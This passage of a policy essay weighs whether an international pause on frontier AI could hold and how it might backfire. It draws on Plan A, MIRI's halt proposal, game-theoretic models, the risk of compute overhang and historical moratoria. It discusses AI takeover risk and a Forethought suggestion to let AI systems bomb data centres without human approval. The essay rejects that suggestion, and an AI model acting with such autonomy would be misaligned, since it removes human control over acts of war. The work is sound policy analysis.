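| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
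| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | The agreement never starts |

The last row shows that a pause is harder to hold when rivals are nearly equal. A follower with its own compute does not depend on diffusion and can catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves the leader little time to notice and respond. Halving the cost of inspection would make an agreement possible even in this case.

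The countries must also believe each other's threats to restart. The game assumes milder risks than the takeoff scenario it accompanies. If racing carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival could count on this. At that level of risk, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. Greater danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives countries more reason to sign one.

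I would not put much weight on these dates, because Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control. The game may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because it treats being overtaken as losing. In the underlying scenario, though, a follower that overtakes a paused leader has nobody left to learn from, and a leader that restarts after the full 36 months still reaches the end of takeoff first. The shrinking response time is a more general problem, because it will arise in any pause that lets chips accumulate and leaves countries free to use them. Designers of an agreement therefore have good reason to start with the chips.

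### Two designs for a mutual pause

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would halt the development of more capable AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them. The members would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer, because better methods can produce a dangerous model within the computation limit. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the catastrophic risks MIRI fears.

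Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, would slow development first and pause it later. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American and Chinese governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. This is feasible because few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. The governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check.

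The two countries would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records should reveal many of the others. The forecasters estimate that the countries could locate 98.5% of them. Owners would move these chips to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors could see how the chips were being used.

The inspectors must confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody is running a large number of undeclared ones. Alexander says the technology for monitoring declared chips would take another one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because the openness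 needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

Once inspection works, companies keep training stronger models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts. Researchers then use these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment until about 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

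Plan A also tries to deal with the chips that accumulate while the deal lasts. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either country shut them down at any time. Governments could also build new data centres where the other side could destroy them without starting a war, such as in Mongolia for the United States and in Canada for China. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the compute that the other had added since the deal began, and the race would resume roughly where it had stopped. None of Gan's examples includes such measures. These measures would remove much of the advantage of cheating late, provided the switches worked and somebody was willing to use them.

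Under the plan, companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models. This could make cheating easier to spot and also weaken the motive to race. Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies would publish more slowly and less completely.

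But openness also lets other countries catch up, which Plan A encourages in order to prevent a monopoly. The two models suggest that a pause is harder to maintain among equals. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when countries are nearly level, and in the agreement game, near-equals have less time to respond to a secret advance. Plan A would therefore depend more on inspectors and kill switches as its participants become more equal.

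### Why a deal cannot last for ever

One of the three reasons Alexander gives in *Introducing Plan A* for finishing the job within a decade or two is that treaties decay. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

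Another problem is that a country could hide the missing 1.5% of chips and use them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In one branch of their scenario, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 top-end chips, when the whole world has about 200 million. The time estimate depends on how many ideas leak to the project from legal research, and members of the team had different intuitions about it.

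Training also gets cheaper. Chips and methods improve every year, so a model that needs an enormous data centre now may later need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Inspectors can find a few hundred enormous data centres but could hardly watch every laboratory on Earth. Governments could delay this by restricting research or the sale of ordinary computers, but those restrictions would increasingly reduce freedom and prosperity.

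A longer pause is harder to sustain even if the yearly risk of collapse stays the same. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. MIRI thinks a halt might need to last for decades, which would require an unusually durable agreement. Plan A's pause is shorter, but at five years it would still last much longer than anything in Gan's examples.

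### Too lenient, or out of reach

People who want a stricter ban worry most that Plan A controls large groups of chips but lets research ideas circulate freely. Somebody might publish a method so efficient that superintelligence no longer needed a large data centre, which would make inspecting data centres useless. The plan's defenders answer that companies would have less reason to look for such methods if they had to share them, and that most improvements in method depend on having a lot of compute. But nobody can be sure that the next improvement will depend on it. MIRI's restrictions on research address this danger directly, but it is much harder for inspectors to tell what a mathematician is working on than to count chips.

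Scher and colleagues also stress that it is hard to predict when companies might build superintelligence. This uncertainty is a reason to stop well short of it, whereas Plan A lets AI reach the level of top experts first.

Some critics propose going further by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. These would take years to rebuild, so a country that left the agreement could not start racing immediately. One of the scenario's writers thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be much more valuable once the world had stopped making them. A critic replies that spies would probably find the stock, and that most of the chips would fail after about five years.

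Others doubt that governments would agree to this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. At one point in the scenario, Chinese and American regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they compromise. A government might reasonably want to know how disputes would be settled before it gave a rival the power to destroy a large part of its economy.

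The critic thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there may be no equally clear sign that a country's AI research has become dangerous, so the two sides could disagree about whether either had broken the deal. A country that depended less on AI might also start the mutual destruction to gain an advantage.

Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that case-by-case bargaining between countries that can see each other's research would still improve on the present race. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Officials on both sides were in constant contact about what each would do next, even while Soviet spies were trying to learn about the atomic bomb. This shows that rivals can cooperate closely without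 much trust. But the two countries were fighting an enemy that both could see, and their cooperation ended soon after that enemy was defeated.

The critic also doubts that China would think it needs a deal. Plan A assumes that the country that is behind will want a deal because it is losing. But China may not think it is losing, since it leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and it may expect to close an eight-month gap in AI. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's motive for a deal but says it would strengthen America's.

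Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms likely to attract one country would repel the other. Washington would probably reject Plan A because it offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. This seems to me the most serious objection, because better inspection doesn't resolve it. An agreement can also be sensitive to the balance of power. In Gan's game, if the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and compliance ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

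The existing arrangements between the two governments fall far short of either design. Their hotline for AI incidents could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither country a way to count the other's chips or inspect its data centres.

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A puts the chance that it or something similar will happen at 5–20%. That range includes the chance that governments never try, so it isn't an estimate of *q*. If governments had a 25% chance of attempting such a pause, the range would imply that an attempt had a 20–80% chance of succeeding. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

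## How could a pause leave the world worse off?

A pause that collapses changes the conditions under which development resumes. Chips will have piled up, rivals may have caught up, and the people who argued for stopping may have lost the public's trust. But any safety research done in the meantime remains useful. So *f*, the chance of a good outcome after a failed pause, can be higher or lower than *m*, the chance if development muddles through. Some of the same harms can also lower *h*, the chance of a good outcome if the pause holds.

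### Overhang

A pause could create an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, a short pause might slightly slow the search for better methods, because researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but chipmakers would keep improving their chips. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use the improved chips. Developers can find and fix faults when AI improves gradually, but a sudden jump would take away that chance.

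The size of the jump depends on what developers do with the extra chips. In Gan's takeoff model, a company's compute quadruples during a one-year pause. The company can then repeat its old path at its old speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees three-eighths for safety research.

The company can instead go back to using half its compute for capability research. That is four times as much compute as it would have used for this research at the same stage without the pause, which Gan assumes doubles its starting pace. By Gan's formula, takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

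Even the faster restart isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan considers a year-long pause at the start of takeoff in which safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, and finishing faster afterwards removes 0.20. But if the pause starts after about month 13 of takeoff, the model the company is holding is already so dangerous that waiting adds more hazard than the faster finish removes.

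The result also depends on Gan's assumption that haste itself adds no danger. Gan acknowledges that this leaves out the main worry about overhang. Step hazard is about 0.69, half the danger in the model. If rushing made each advance a quarter more dangerous on average, that would add 0.17 and cancel the whole benefit. This is a thin margin, since developers in a hurry have less time to study each model before they train the next.

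A pause that produces useful safety research can go further wrong before it leaves the world worse off. At Gan's fitted productivity, six months of research at the usual share removes about 40% of all later hazard, and a year removes 64%. The table shows what this implies for *f* if the pause then collapses. The last four rows are calculated from Gan's figures, with invented values for how dangerous the restart is.

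| What happens | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 25% |
| A year's pause in which safety research achieves nothing | 30% |
| Collapse after six useful months, with a restart as dangerous as the original takeoff | 43% |
| Collapse after six useful months, with a restart twice as dangerous | 19% |
| Collapse after a useful year, with a restart twice as dangerous | 37% |
| Collapse after a useful year, with a restart three times as dangerous | 22% |

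A failed pause is worse than no pause only if its collapse increases the danger by more than the research done during the pause reduced it. If the pause collapsed after six months, the restart would have to be more than about 1.7 times as dangerous as the original takeoff to leave the world worse off. After a year, it would have to be more than about 2.8 times as dangerous. The calculation covers only one company and assumes that whoever restarts has the safety knowledge and uses it.

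### Limiting the build-up

Plan A would last far longer than Gan's one-year pause, and it would hold back software while the supply of chips kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden towers to study it from. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* attributes the objection to the researcher Tom Davidson.

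In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about three times faster, which would still shorten the year to about five weeks in 2033.

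Methods would pile up too, because companies would keep publishing new algorithms and regulators would ban the ones they considered too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

Forethought points out that the harm from an overhang depends on how bad things would have been anyway. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. But suppose the risk under muddling through is 10%, and a lack of compute would have prevented any explosion. If Plan A then collapsed, the overhang could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed. People who are optimistic about muddling through therefore have more reason to fear an overhang.

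*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, gives three reasons for building the chips. Researchers need better AI during the slowdown to help with alignment, and governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. Plentiful compute also lets companies choose less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in words people can read. But the writer agrees that if the deal broke down with all those chips in place, the world could easily be in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

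Plan A's answer to a failed deal is a mutual threat to destroy compute. The paper expects that each side would wreck its own new data centres as it withdrew, and that both would fall back on an agreed reserve of chips, split between them in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

Forethought doubts that countries could enforce a pause by destroying a cheating country's data centres. If an intelligence explosion took only days, it might be over before inspectors noticed it, or the cheating country might copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed. A third power would make enforcement harder. For example, if some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and others only within China's, America would have to rely on China to stop Europe if it cheated.

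Forethought worries most about whether leaders would carry out the threat to destroy a cheating rival's compute. Nuclear deterrence works because nobody wants to use the weapons, but Plan A needs governments that are willing to follow through. A government that caught its rival cheating could destroy the rival's compute and lose its own, or keep its data centres and race. Later in the scenario, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because they could quickly rebuild what was lost, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

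As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but the reason for the pause is that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI trustworthy. That is also a reason not to give AI systems the authority to start what might become a war.

Governments could instead ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Developers would then have much less computing power with which to race ahead if the agreement collapsed. But better software is easier to steal than chips, and it may also lead sooner to models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with a limit on hardware because it is easier to reverse. Governments could permit more chips later, but they would be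 very reluctant to demolish data centres worth trillions of dollars.

Representative Ocasio-Cortez's bill to suspend data-centre construction seems better in this respect than a ban on training alone, because it would limit the build-up of computing capacity and a training ban would not.

### Research that moves elsewhere

A pause can also shift AI development to less careful people. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose listed ways this could happen, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Illegal labs in countries that had paused could rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety could join foreign companies without having to move, and governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. Legal companies would look for loopholes, perhaps by keeping their models under the legal parameter limit but using them more efficiently.

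A pause could also move some of the work into a country's own military. Bostrom notes that a government might exempt national security from its pause. Development would then continue there with less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses, and perhaps less competent alignment research. The exemption would also make it easier for leaders to use AI to seize power at home.

Displacement can do more harm than anything in the table above. In Gan's two-country model, *f* is 3% and *m* is 20% under the risk ceiling that backfires.

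The best reply is that China would slow down too, since its progress depends largely on copying American work, as Daniel Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Chips are also harder to move than researchers. According to Forethought, Plan A's scenario gives America about 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%, so a researcher who left America to escape a pause would have far less compute to work with. These protections weaken as rivals build their own chips and run out of American work to copy.

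The danger in a mutual pause is a hidden AI project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate, by a colleague of the writer, that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. It puts the chance that a hidden project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to act before they want to, at about 20%.

Openness increases the risk from hidden projects. One team estimates, based on its own judgment, that these projects could use about 38% of all progress if companies published their methods, compared with 7% if governments guarded the methods as closely as possible. Yet under the strictest secrecy, outsiders would learn almost nothing relevant to safety, and countries would find it much harder to check whether others were following the rules. Plan A accepts more leakage in exchange for better oversight.

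If Plan A failed, it could also change who wins the AI race. By 2040 in the scenario, China's compute has risen from a tenth of America's to more than half, and China knows how the best American models work. Forethought fears that if the plan failed and nobody destroyed the chips, China might win the renewed race and put the whole world under one dictator. That would not meet the definition of a good outcome, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

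### A pause that never ends

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and he put the chance of one at 10–50%.

Barnett described several ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power that became a complete phase-out. Or governments could set rules so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Building nuclear plants has remained legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

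He thought a pause on AI would naturally be extended. If the law required companies to prove that a model was safe, they would have to rule out that it was hiding its intentions, and he doubted that they could do this even in decades. An overhang would add to the pressure to extend the pause, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities officials would fear when lifting it.

Bostrom adds that people may procrastinate, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Even if they don't procrastinate, the people in charge at any given time might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, after which a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent such delays, but a single dominant developer or a worldwide agreement could remove that competition.

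David Manheim, who favoured a pause until there was a regulator, said the debate had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he didn't believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander thought technology would eventually end the pause, whatever governments wanted. Even with drastic restrictions on computing, he could push an online forecasting tool's date for the singularity back only from 2040 to 2070. A commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that governments would lift a global pause once there was a consensus to do so, which doesn't quite answer Barnett's point that the consensus might never come.

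An endless pause would deprive people of cures and wealth, but a humanity that stayed in control without superintelligence would still meet the definition of a good outcome. The pause lowers *h* only if something else destroys or subjugates people while they wait. Alexander put the risk of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but gave a better than even chance that a century without AI would end in extinction or social collapse, most likely through synthetic biology.

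If that danger were spread evenly over time, about 32 years of waiting would add as much risk as the 20% Alexander feared from AI. But he also expects these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so the first decade of waiting would add much less risk than an even spread implies. His estimate is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it gives little reason to oppose a pause of a few years. Alexander drew much the same conclusion.

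### What enforcement requires

Barnett thought a very long pause would probably require a global police state. He argued that governments can't get rid of tax havens, and that a country that built advanced AI while others abstained would gain much more than a tax haven does. He also estimated that training human-level AI might eventually take only as much computation as about $1 million bought in 2023.

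There is evidence that the price of computation halves every two to three years. In computer vision, better methods also halve the amount of computation needed about every nine months. If both trends continued, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost less than $1 million six years later. Without the better methods, it would still cost nearly $200 million. Most of the pressure for intrusive enforcement therefore comes from better methods, and to stop them spreading, governments would have to police what researchers write and say to each other.

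Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He argued that global treaties go wrong because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and that people who supported a ban on frontier AI would turn against it once it affected their laptops. The commenter on Bostrom's paper also argued that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without being totalitarian, and that large data centres are no harder to control.

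Both replies are convincing for a pause of a few years, while dangerous AI still needs a very large data centre. Alexander's is less reassuring about a long pause, because it avoids tyranny only if the ban collapses. If voters abandoned a ban after 15 years, the accumulated chips and methods would all become available at once. Barnett's critics therefore have to accept the risk of either tyranny or this sudden release, unless the pause ends before dangerous AI can be trained without such a data centre.

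Enforcing a pause could do harm even without creating a police state. An official who decides which companies may train models has power over all of them, and a ruler with an exempt military project has even more. Bostrom thinks a strict international ban with no national security exemption might avoid some of these dangers, but he also thinks it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause on its own. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but in late 2026 that could happen within weeks.

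### Weak pauses and public support

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Besides the harms above, he worries about bad regulation that keeps companies busy with paperwork and slows useful products without reducing the real danger. A campaign could alert governments to AI's strategic value and so intensify the race. It could also turn AI into a bitter partisan issue, or unite the industry against the people who warn about AI's dangers. If governments ignored the warnings and nothing terrible happened, they might ignore the next ones too. Bostrom calls these possibilities "quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also notes that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by making increased funding for safety research look like a reasonable compromise.

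The commenter dismissed most of the list as straw men. They said people might well have thought a pause pointless in 2023, but not in 2026, which seems right given the Hugging Face attack. They also thought the industry was already uniting to defend itself, so pause campaigners weren't to blame for that. Finally, they saw no reason a pause would cause a recession, since the economy had prospered without superintelligence. That last argument is hasty, because investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of much better AI and could lose a lot of money if governments postponed it.

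The commenter's main argument was that cheating, overhang and displacement only show that a pause can fail, and that racing ahead might still be more dangerous. The commenter is right that a list of things that could go wrong isn't a case for muddling through. But how a pause fails matters, because one that gives the lead to a reckless developer could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

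A badly designed pause can also do less good than hoped, even while it holds. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a "great future" if Plan A runs for ten years as intended. The estimate falls to 50% for a ten-year slowdown that only caps compute and doesn't exempt safety research, and to 20% for no slowdown. Design alone therefore changes *h* by 45 points in these estimates, though they are personal judgments and a "great future" is a higher bar than a good outcome as defined here.

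The writer adds that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments run badly, can be worse than none because it uses up political will and lead time while chips accumulate. The writer still thinks even a naive slowdown would probably help on balance.

### Three moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before. Three well-known cases show some of these harms in practice, though they can't establish how often such pauses go wrong.

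In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers apparently complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match each type of experiment to a level of containment, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most of the work then resumed, though the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

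This moratorium is the best precedent for a short pause that ends when people know how to proceed safely. It was also much easier than pausing AI would be, because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants, and no industry had billions of dollars at stake. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The moratorium didn't cause this, but the Soviet programme shows how secret work can grow while scientists elsewhere are being careful.

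The nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel to a pause between AI rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958. Diplomats spent the next three years negotiating a permanent ban but could not agree on inspections. Meanwhile, scientists worked on better ways to detect underground explosions, and weapons designers continued their design work. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

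That was a small overhang, with designs that had piled up for three years and a country that had secretly prepared to test them. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that America would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The three countries still reached an agreement in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Barnett counted the moratorium among temporary bans that became permanent, but it had collapsed before the treaty replaced it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because bomb designs don't improve themselves once testing resumes, as AI might. A burst of AI development could therefore be more dangerous than the burst of nuclear tests, and the world might not survive it.

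In the third case, the United States stopped funding research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It did this in October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, and also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and officials later exempted several. An advisory board spent much of the pause studying the risks and benefits, with the help of a contractor's report. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review for the most dangerous proposals.

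A regulator for frontier AI could work in a similar way, and would have the same trouble deciding what the rules covered. In 2016 officials decided that experiments in Wuhan combining parts of bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause, and people still argue about whether they were right. The government could also enforce that pause simply by withholding funding, which would have less effect on AI companies because most of their money comes from investors and customers.

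The first pause also did not use up support for another. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, though it took a pandemic, and a bitter dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, to revive the idea.

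## How much weight should the claim of near-certain failure carry?

At worst, a failed pause eliminates whatever chance of a good outcome humanity would have had without it. That loss could be as large as 60 percentage points if muddling through would end well 60% of the time, but no more than 5 if it would end well only 5% of the time. MIRI's claim therefore matters a great deal to the decision, and someone who accepts it can sensibly support a pause that will probably collapse.

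### What a low *m* does to the break-even chance

An attempted pause gains *h* − *m* if it holds and loses *m* − *f* if it fails. The break-even chance introduced earlier is the loss as a share of the gain and loss together:

*q** = (*m* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

The table applies this to three views, using invented numbers. The pessimist's view is close to MIRI's, and the optimist thinks a pause would do a little harm even if it held.

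| View | *m* | *h* | *f* | Gain if the pause holds | Loss if it fails | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 30% | 3% | 25 points | 2 points | 7% |
| Middle | 60% | 80% | 50% | 20 points | 10 points | 33% |
| Optimist | 95% | 93% | 90% | −2 points | 5 points | None (a pause never pays) |

The pessimist risks 2 points to gain 25, so a pause with a 10% chance of holding is worth attempting. Even if a failed pause meant certain doom (*f* = 0), the pessimist's break-even chance would be only 17%. The person in the middle expects a similar gain but has five times as much to lose. For the optimist, the formula gives a break-even chance of 167%, so no pause is worth attempting.

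An attempt to pause can have a low break-even chance and still be unlikely to save anyone. A pause with a one-in-ten chance of holding raises the pessimist's chance of a good outcome from 5% to 5.7%.

### Someone who isn't sure which view is right

Most people will want to give each view some probability of being correct. They can then average *m*, *h* and *f*, weighting each view by that probability, and put the averages into the formula. This works because the overall chance of a good outcome is a weighted average of the chances on each view. It assumes that the pause is equally likely to hold whichever view is right. Averaging the three break-even chances instead would mislead, because the optimist's meaningless 167% would dominate the result.

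Suppose someone keeps the odds of the middle view against the optimist's at five to three, but varies the probability they give the pessimist's view.

| Credence in the pessimist | Average *m* | Average *h* | Average *f* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 65.0% | 41% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 32% |
| 50% | 39.1% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 22% |

Going from dismissing the pessimist to giving them even odds roughly halves the break-even chance. That is a large change, but 22% is still three times the pessimist's own figure, and plenty of proposed pauses might have less chance than that of holding. One can also ask how much credence in the pessimist it would take to justify a particular pause:

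| Chance that the pause holds | Credence in the pessimist needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 2% |

A pause with a 10% chance of holding is worth attempting only for someone almost fully convinced by the pessimist. If the chance is above 41%, it is worth attempting even for someone who gives the pessimist's view no credence.

The milder disagreement between the optimist and the middle view matters about as much. If someone gives the pessimist no credence, switching from favouring the middle view by five to three to favouring the optimist by five to three raises the break-even chance from 41% to 52%. That change is slightly larger than the nine points from giving the pessimist 20% credence.

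### Doom that a pause would not prevent

The break-even chance depends only on what a pause would gain if it held and what it would lose if it failed. The level of *m* matters only because it limits the possible loss at one end of the scale and the possible gain at the other.

Suppose someone fairly hopeful about muddling through puts *m* at 80%. If a pause would raise this to 95% when it held and lower it to 78% when it failed, the break-even chance is only 12%. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve even with decades of extra work might put *m* at 5%, *h* at 6% and *f* at 3%. Their break-even chance is 67%, although they are just as pessimistic about muddling through as the pessimist in the table.

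If this despairing view replaces the pessimist's in the mixture and gets 50% credence, the break-even chance is 44%, slightly above the 41% without it. Someone who believes humanity is probably doomed either way should decide almost entirely by what would happen in the worlds where it isn't doomed.

Yudkowsky thinks a short pause would help very little, so an *h* of 30% represents MIRI's view only for a halt that could last decades. That means *q* has to be the chance that such a long halt would hold.

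More extreme claims of doom can also lower *h*. In Gan's model, if research would raise a 5% chance of survival to 22%, the same research would raise a 0.5% chance to only 7%. Yudkowsky once gave Kevin Roose 0.5% as the chance of survival.

Roussel and colleagues find that the more each country fears losing control, the better a mutual pause suits it, so the claim might also raise *q*.

### Can an argument justify 99.5%?

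Very confident estimates have a weakness that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe using the opposite kind of claim. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and physicists calculated that the chance was tiny. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

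P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

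The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. In one example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10% to 10.001%. But they note that it lowers extremely high estimates, just as it raises extremely low ones.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe under muddling through is 99.5% if MIRI's argument is sound and 30% if it isn't. Someone who is 95% sure of the argument should put the overall chance at about 96%, someone who is 80% sure at about 86%, and someone who is 50% sure at about 65%. For the person who is 80% sure, *m* is about 14% instead of 0.5%, and nearly all of that 14% comes from the possibility that MIRI is wrong. Someone would have to be about 94% sure of the argument to keep the overall chance above 95%.

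Ord and colleagues collected error rates from ordinary science, which bear on how sure anyone could reasonably be. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors that a reader with a calculator could find, mostly from rounding and copying.

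Ord and colleagues also distinguish calculation errors from errors in the model and the underlying theory. MIRI's argument contains hardly any calculation, so the main risk is an error in its theory or model. MIRI might have drawn the wrong lesson from evolution, for example, or overlooked a way to survive. Such errors are harder to find than arithmetic mistakes. Nobody has measured how often arguments of this kind are wrong, but they are probably no more reliable than the statistics in *Nature*.

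MIRI could reply that its conclusion doesn't rest on one argument. Even if alignment were easier than it expects, for instance, a careless developer might still cause a catastrophe, so the risk could be far above 30% even if part of the argument failed. If that risk were 80%, someone who was 80% sure of the argument would be back to an overall risk of 96%. A second, independent argument would also reduce the chance that all the support for the conclusion is flawed. But MIRI's reasons aren't fully independent. Several depend on the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to the one critical try, so an error in that claim would weaken all of those reasons.

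The same correction applies to people who are extremely confident that AI is safe. If someone estimates a 0.12% risk, but their reasoning has a 5% chance of being badly wrong and the risk in that case would be 20%, the overall risk is about 1.1%, nine times their estimate.

### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics ended at that 0.12% after an experiment that tested how much discussion could narrow the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

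The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the Institute's 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose the two groups to disagree, the gap between them doesn't measure how much opinion differs in general.

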